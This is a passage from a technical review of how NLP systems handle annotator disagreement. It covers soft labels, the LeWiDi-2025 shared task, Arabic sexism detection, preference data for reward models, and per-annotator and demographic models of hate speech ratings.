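Another approach, Dawid-Skene labels, worked well on Phrase Detectives, whose players varied widely in accuracy. It gave 92.8%, about the same as the soft loss and two points better than majority voting. Uma and colleagues conclude that soft labels can replace gold ones when a dataset is large and has many labels per item from accurate annotators. This is plausible, but CIFAR-10H is the only one of the six that clearly meets those conditions. The datasets also differ in so many ways that six of them cannot show which difference matters. The entailment results are weak evidence either way, because the dataset has only 800 items and even training on gold labels reached just 61% on a yes-or-no question.

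### Evidence from subjective tasks

None of the six datasets covers subjective disagreement, so the comparison leaves out the tasks for which perspectivists make their strongest case. Uma and colleagues suggest that soft evaluation would suit these tasks better than hard evaluation, but they do not test this.

More recent results on subjective or interpretive tasks are mixed. On hate speech, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that soft labels did not significantly improve performance on any group of posts that annotators disagreed about. For posts with disagreement over the "offensive" label, the score was 0.462 with soft labels and 0.454 without (p = 0.15).

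*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) had better results with arguments that leave a step unstated. The soft-label model found 70.6% of the implicit cases, up from 60.8% with majority-vote labels. Annotators disagreed most about these cases, and majority voting tended to label them as containing no such argument. The two models also used different training objectives, so the gain may not come from the disagreement alone. For emotions in text, *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports that soft labels gave much lower soft-evaluation error and roughly similar hard scores, broadly in line with the six older datasets.

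### The 2025 shared task

In a shared task, organisers release data and teams compete to build the best system for it. The Learning with Disagreements series began in 2021, and Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe its third edition. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets:

- 7,036 conversational responses, rated from 1 to 6 for sarcasm
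- 18,778 replies to social media posts in nine languages, labelled ironic or not
- 500 pairs of questions, rated from −5 to 5 for how closely one paraphrases the other
- 500 entailment items from *VariErr NLI*, the dataset whose annotators explained and reviewed their labels.

Teams could predict the distribution of labels for each item, the label each annotator would choose, or both. Earlier editions had scored distributions with cross-entropy. Leonardelli and colleagues dropped it, citing a 2024 study by Rizzi and colleagues that found several of its properties counterintuitive. One practical problem is that a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.67 when annotators split three to two, but zero when they all agree. Another is that the loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to a label someone chose.

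The organisers used Manhattan distance for irony and entailment, which adds up the differences between the two distributions. For the comment with soft label (0.6, 0.4), a prediction of (0.99, 0.01) scores 0.39 + 0.39 = 0.78. A perfect prediction scores 0, and the worst score for a yes-or-no label is 2. They used Wasserstein distance for the two rating scales, because it also takes into account how far off a prediction is along the scale. If every annotator rates a response 2 for sarcasm, predicting 3 scores 1 and predicting 6 scores 4, whereas Manhattan distance would give both the worst score, 2.

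Manhattan distance also has a weakness, because a model can score well on it by ignoring disagreement when it cannot tell which comments caused it. Suppose annotators all found two comments harmless but split evenly on a third, and the model cannot tell the three apart. The model gets the lowest total distance by predicting that everyone will find all three harmless.

Opt-ICL ranked first overall in both tasks, while twinhter did best on the two small datasets. The baseline in the table always gives the most frequent answer from the training data. Lower scores are better.

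| Dataset | Distribution: baseline | Distribution: Opt-ICL | Distribution: twinhter | Individual labels: baseline | Individual labels: Opt-ICL | Individual labels: twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.228 |
| Irony | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.447 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.319 |
| Paraphrase | 3.231 | 1.200 | 0.983 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Entailment | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.233 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

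Opt-ICL is a large language model further trained on more than 40 datasets with a lot of annotator disagreement. When it predicts an annotator's label, its prompt includes as many of that person's earlier answers as possible. Twinhter uses a smaller language model and treats each text-annotator pair as a separate training example. Both systems, like second-place DeMeVa, predicted individual labels and then combined them into a distribution. This suggests that knowing who chose which label helps even when only the overall split matters.

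The gains on irony were small. Opt-ICL got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, against 31.6% for always guessing the most common label, and no other team significantly beat that guess. The paraphrase and entailment data come from the same four annotators throughout, so a system can learn a lot about each of them. The annotators also explained their labels, and the leading systems used those explanations. An explanation often reveals the label, so the low error rates may not carry over to data without explanations. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well these systems would do with new people.

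### Where models go wrong on Arabic sexism

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, looked at which items models get wrong. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and had three native speakers of each dialect judge whether the comments in that dialect were sexist. All three agreed on 65.9% of comments.

Much of the disagreement appears to reflect consistent differences of judgement. When annotators labelled 96 of the comments again in a later session, they gave the same answer as before 93.4% of the time on average. Two different annotators agreed on only about 77% of comments across the dataset, and random error alone would not produce such a gap. The repeated comments may have been easier than the rest, but the gap is much wider than the one Abercrombie and colleagues found with deliberately contentious items.

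Bazaid and Zubiaga tested two Arabic language models they had trained on the majority-vote labels, along with GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model they prompted with the annotators' definition of sexism. These models were wrong on 30–45% of contested comments and 9–23% of unanimous ones. One of the three annotators always disagrees with the majority on a contested comment, so an annotator picked at random would be "wrong" 33% of the time, about as often as the better models. Four other Arabic language models had a smaller gap between their error rates on contested and unanimous comments, or no gap on Egyptian comments, because they flagged many comments that all the annotators considered harmless.

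Models with similar overall scores also made opposite kinds of mistakes. On the combined test set, macro-F1, which averages performance on sexist and non-sexist comments, was 0.799 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.771 for the better of the two trained models. Of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, 71–86% were false alarms, often on religious advice about modest dress, which the annotators mostly did not consider sexist. The trained models missed 12–26% of the comments that all three annotators called sexist, while GPT-5.6 Terra missed 3–11%. A moderator choosing between the models would need to know whether false alarms or missed sexist comments do more harm.

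Training on soft labels barely changed macro-F1. Averaged over the three dialects, it lowered the Manhattan distance from 0.508 to 0.486, but most of the models moved closer to the annotators on contested comments and further away on unanimous ones. They became less certain overall but learned little about which comments divide people. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, the best model was less certain about the contested one only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple model based on word frequencies reached up to 60%. Better average scores under soft evaluation therefore don't mean that a model can reliably pick out comments for human review.

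### Split votes in preference data

Similar choices arise in training chatbots. Developers ask people which of two responses to a prompt they prefer, train a reward model to predict the answers, and use its scores to improve the chatbot. A majority vote gives a three-to-two preference the same label as a unanimous one. In the usual design, the gap between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that people will prefer the first. A 60% preference corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With a majority-vote label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows past that point, so training exaggerates a narrow preference.

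*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts the votes in four preference datasets into soft labels, which keep the size of the majority but not the strength of each preference. In the MultiPref dataset, "clearly better" and "slightly better" both count as one vote, and a tie counts as half a vote for each response. If three people slightly prefer one response and two strongly prefer the other, the soft label is still 0.6 for the first. In PersonalLLM, another of the four datasets, the ten voters are reward models, so the soft labels record how much models disagree, which may differ from how much people would.

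## Predicting how individual annotators judge hate speech

A multi-annotator model predicts each annotator's label separately, and any vote can be taken afterwards. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tested this approach on hate speech and emotions, partly because majority-vote labels can contradict each other. If different people label two posts containing the same phrase, the majority may call one post hateful and the other harmless. A model trained on these votes then learns from conflicting examples, even if every annotator was consistent.

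### One output per annotator

Their hate speech data was the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators worked on it, and each post has labels from about three of them. Their main model, which they call multi-task, works as follows:

1. BERT, a language model already trained on general text, turns a post into a list of 768 numbers. All annotators share this part, the encoder.
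2. Each annotator has a separate output layer, or head. It turns the 768 numbers into the probability that this annotator would label the post as hate speech.
3. In training, the loss for a post is the sum of the losses for the labels it has. If annotators 2, 7 and 11 labelled it, only their three heads count.
4. That loss adjusts the encoder as well as the three heads, so every head benefits from posts its annotator never labelled.
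5. For a new post, all 18 heads make a prediction. If a single label is necessary, the majority of the 18 decides it.

Davani and colleagues compared this model with a baseline trained on majority-vote labels and with two other multi-annotator designs. In the table, precision is the share of flagged posts that most annotators called hateful. Recall is the share of posts called hateful by most annotators that the model flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

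| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (majority-vote labels) | 49.53 | 68.78 | 57.32 | 20.5 |
| 18 separate models | 63.98 | 46.09 | 53.54 | 158.4 |
| One layer with 18 outputs | 66.02 | 50.16 | 56.94 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task (18 heads) | 59.03 | 59.98 | 59.49 | 22.3 |

The multi-task model beat the baseline by about two points and took barely longer to train. The separate models did worst, probably because each was trained only on the posts that one annotator had labeled.

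Whether modelling the annotators produced the gain is less clear. One layer with 18 outputs is mathematically almost the same as 18 heads, since each head is a single layer reading the same 768 numbers. Yet the 18-output layer scored about 2.5 points lower than the 18 heads, so training details can apparently change the score by more than the multi-task model's lead. The baseline also flagged about 39% more posts than the majority did (68.78/49.53 = 1.39), and a stricter threshold might have narrowed the gap.

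The multi-task model had an F1 of 63.20 when scored against individual annotators' labels. Davani and colleagues did not score the baseline this way, so the result doesn't show whether a separate head for each annotator predicts that person's labels better than one shared prediction would.

### Predicted variance

Having 18 predictions also gives a measure of uncertainty. For yes-or-no labels, the variance is

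variance = (votes for hate × votes against) / (total votes)²

One "hate" vote in three gives a variance of (1 × 2)/3² = 0.22. A unanimous vote gives 0 and an even split gives 0.25, the maximum. The same formula applies to the heads, so if seven of the 18 predict "hate", the predicted variance is (7 × 11)/18² = 0.24.

Predicted variance tracked the annotators' actual disagreement better than two standard measures of a model's confidence. The variance averaged 0.049 when the multi-task model's prediction matched the majority label and 0.170 when it did not, so a platform could send high-variance posts to human moderators. Variance is less useful for finding hate speech the model missed, because among posts that the majority called hateful, it averaged almost the same for those the model caught (0.140) and those it missed (0.141).

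Predicting disagreement may also not require separate heads. Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict the variance directly, and its correlation with actual disagreement was 0.47, similar to that of the multi-task model.

### Annotators with few labels

Results were weaker on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that 82 people labelled for emotions. The multi-task model beat the baseline on only two of six emotions, joy and sadness. Twenty-nine annotators had labelled fewer than 1,000 training comments, and the emotions are rare (annotators marked fear in 1.6% of comments on average), so some heads had no positive examples.

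With only the 53 most active annotators, the multi-task model did better on four emotions (anger, fear, sadness and surprise), but each gain was under one point, and the losses on disgust and joy were larger. Both models averaged 45.3 over the six emotions, and their ranges across repeated runs largely overlapped.

Training a model with thousands of heads takes a manageable amount of computing power, although Davani and colleagues expected it to take too much. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues trained the same kind of model with 5,002 heads. Each head added only 1,538 parameters to an encoder with 125 million. But each annotator had labelled about 22 comments, which is little evidence of how a person judges.

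Davani and colleagues had suggested grouping annotators who agree with one another, and Belay, Ahmad and colleagues developed a method for doing so in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026). They measure each pair's agreement on the items both annotators labelled, usually with Cohen's kappa, and use one minus that score as the distance between them. A clustering algorithm then sorts the annotators into groups, usually three. Each group votes on each item, and the model has one head per group.

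In a Nigerian Pidgin sentiment dataset, for example, one of the 11 annotators supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676. Grouping the annotators produced three sets of 9,736, 1,266 and 8,208 labels. The second set is still small, but every head has more than a thousand examples.

The next table gives macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the labels) for four of the datasets. The last two columns are for multi-task models.

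| Dataset | Annotators | Majority-vote labels | One head per annotator | One head per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab Hate Corpus | 18 | 47.4 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| GoEmotions | 82 | 46.0 | 45.2 | 50.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin sentiment | 11 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 62.5 |
| Igbo hate speech | 6 | 83.7 | 88.2 | 84.0 |

Belay and colleagues compared grouped and individual heads on 15 datasets, and the grouped heads did better on 11. This is reasonable evidence that grouping helps when some annotators have few labels. The GoEmotions result is less certain because the scores without grouping are averages of Davani and colleagues' results, which came from a different language model.

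The comparison with majority voting is much weaker. The majority-vote models had apparently learned to predict the most common label every time. On the Gab corpus, the majority-vote model had a macro-F1 of 47.4, and never predicting "hate" would give about 47.5. On the Nigerian Pidgin data, the majority-vote model scored 23.5, and always predicting "negative" would give about 23.7. Davani and colleagues' baseline would have a macro-F1 of roughly 76 on the Gab corpus, higher than the grouped model's score.

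Belay and colleagues also scored every method against majority-vote labels, so their results show how well grouping recovers the majority's answer, but not whether it preserves minority views. An annotator who often disagrees with the rest of their group is still outvoted within it.

### Estimating the targeted group's ratings

Another way to handle few labels per person is to give the model descriptions of the annotators, so that it can learn from people who resemble each other. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) used such descriptions to estimate how the people a comment targets would rate it. In its data, collected by Kumar and colleagues, five people rated each comment from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive), and each person rated about 20 comments.

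Their system has two modules:

- **The rating module** reads a comment along with a short description of an annotator, and predicts that person's rating. The description gives demographics, such as age, race and politics, and survey answers, such as whether the person thinks toxic comments are a problem.
- **The target module** reads the comment and writes the names of the groups it might harm. It learned this from a separate dataset.

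The system then finds the annotators who belong to those groups and uses their predicted ratings to estimate the group's opinion.

Fleisig and colleagues measured the average gap between predicted and actual ratings. For individual ratings, the gap was 0.88 with the text alone, 0.79 after adding either demographics or survey answers, and 0.69 with both. For the average rating by members of the targeted group, the gap fell from 0.76 to 0.59.

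Fleisig and colleagues call the improvement in average ratings unsurprising because the baseline had no information about who rated each comment. The comparison shows that information about the raters helps, a more modest result than the reported improvements of 22% for both individual and target-group ratings might suggest.

The figure of 0.59 also doesn't measure how well the two modules work together. On 100 comments the researchers labelled by hand, the target module identified exactly the right groups in 58% and at least one right group in 81%. When it identifies the wrong group, the test compares predicted and actual ratings for members of that group, so the mistake doesn't necessarily raise the error.

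A model given the text and only three annotator features (race, social media use and whether the person considers toxic posts a problem) had an error of 0.79, the same as one given full demographics. Results for single features are harder to trust. The error was 0.88 with text alone but rose to 1.0 when only gender or only political leaning was added. A useless feature should barely change the error, so those models probably trained badly.

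### Whether the targeted group should have more say

Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of a targeted group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms the group, because they are most affected and are likely to have relevant experience. This is a normative claim, and accurate predictions can't establish it. Even if a model predicted a group's ratings perfectly, people could still disagree about how much weight those ratings should have.

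Some evidence supports the argument from experience. Davani and colleagues cite a study by Patton and colleagues in which people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own lives and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. People who know how a community talks are more likely to understand what a tweet means, though the difference alone doesn't show which group was right.

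Being affected by a comment is a less reliable guide to whose opinion should count more. The target groups in the model's output include racist people, who may well be offended by criticism of racism but have no special authority on whether it is hateful. Fleisig and colleagues also acknowledge that comments setting one group against another are difficult. Members of the two groups may judge such a comment differently, and someone has to decide which groups' opinions deserve extra weight. Xu and Jurgens find a similar gap across the field, where most fairness tests measure differences between groups but don't define a fair outcome.

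Fleisig and colleagues propose a use that is easier to defend. Their system would flag comments for human moderators to review when the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority.

One objection is that members of a group disagree with each other, so an average can misrepresent many of them. Fleisig and colleagues reply that their model also predicts the variance among members, with an error of 1.22, compared with 1.69 for the baseline. They accept that predictions are no substitute for including minority annotators, and suggest using them to decide where to collect more labels from a community. This is a good answer as long as developers then collect those labels.

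### How much demographics reveal about one person

Another objection is that demographics may be weak evidence about an individual. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Even if white annotators are more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, a particular white annotator may not.

In a 2023 experiment, Orlikowski and colleagues added a layer for each demographic group between the shared encoder and the annotators' output heads. They used 111,780 labels from the same source that Fleisig and colleagues used, and tested gender, age, education and sexual orientation one at a time. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random. For women's labels, macro-F1 was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. They found no significant improvement for any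 group.

This is consistent with Fleisig and colleagues' result, because Orlikowski and colleagues added demographics to a model that already had a head for each annotator, whereas Fleisig and colleagues added them to a model with no information about the annotator. Demographics can be useful when nothing else is available and still add little once a model has learned from an annotator's past labels.

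In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested predictions for new annotators. They fine-tuned Llama 3, a large language model, on five datasets covering offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. For annotators who appeared in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions, but adding an ID number for each person helped much more. For new annotators, the demographics made almost no difference.

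Among familiar annotators, predictions improved mostly for those whose combination of demographics was unique in the test data. They did not improve consistently for people with common combinations. The model apparently used the demographics to identify individuals and learned little about how groups judge.

Something similar may have happened in Fleisig and colleagues' experiment. They divided their data by comment, so the same person could appear in both training and testing, and fewer than 9% of the full sets of answers were shared by more than one person. However, adding ID numbers raised the model's error from 0.88 to 0.92, which suggests that it was not simply recognising people. They think the model may make poor use of numbers that have no meaning as text. Each person's 20 or so ratings may also have been too few to learn from, compared with averages of 41 to 350 in the 2025 experiments.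 Testing the model on new annotators would help show whether it relied on recognising people.

Answers to more specific questions seem to predict ratings better. In *Who and What?* (2026), the only individual characteristics that consistently predicted toxicity ratings were whether annotators were fine with seeing the particular post and whether they thought it should be removed. But these answers are so close to a toxicity rating that they are little help in predicting one.

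### When demographics help

Demographics may be more useful for predicting averages than for predicting individual labels. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, across three datasets, no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same item. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. Demographics gave no consistent benefit in predicting individual labels.

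Averaging makes small group effects easier to detect. Suppose individual quirks add 0.2 to the squared error when a model predicts one person's label. If the quirks are independent across people, they add only 0.2/50 = 0.004 when the model predicts the average of 50 people's labels. If using demographics reduced the error by 0.01, the improvement would be hard to notice in the first case and obvious in the second.

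In Wang and colleagues' trained models, adding demographics and explicit reasoning about them reduced the squared error for whole-population averages from 0.120 to 0.075. Part of this gain may come simply from varying the input. Without demographics, the model gets the same input for every annotator, so its yes-or-no answers may vary too little to produce a realistic average. Changing the description varies the answers, even if the changes are uninformative. When Wang and colleagues converted the averages back to yes or no, F1 rose only from 0.412 to 0.421.

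The way a model uses demographics also matters. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) added demographics to the prompts of three language models without training them further, and performance fell in five of six tests. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that asking a model to answer as a member of a group was unreliable and often the worst prompting method.

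Cai and Zafarani did better with a model that first makes a prediction from the text, then adjusts it using demographics, mainly when that prediction is uncertain. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen hateful or offensive example above a harmless one. On a small set of offensiveness ratings, AUC was 71.6% with text alone, 73.9% with demographics always added and 75.7% with the selective method. On a much larger hate speech dataset, where every test annotator was new, the selective method raised AUC only from 87.1% to 87.4%.

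### Privacy

A head trained on one person's labels models that person's views, which can be sensitive when the subject is hate speech. Davani and colleagues advise considering the size of the annotator pool to protect anonymity. They also warn that developers could give less weight to heads that disagree with the majority to improve accuracy on majority-vote labels, and that this could marginalise minority views more than voting does. Their suggestion of keeping only the best-performing heads carries the same risk, unless developers judge each head by how well it predicts its own annotator's labels.

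Fleisig and colleagues' approach does not require tracking a person's ratings across comments, and their three-feature result suggests that projects could ask fewer intrusive questions. But few annotators in their data shared the same answers, which shows that a detailed description can identify someone almost as well as an ID number. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point to differential privacy, a family of methods that limit how much a trained model can reveal about any one person. Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that a project with enough labels from each annotator can often omit the demographic questions without losing accuracy.
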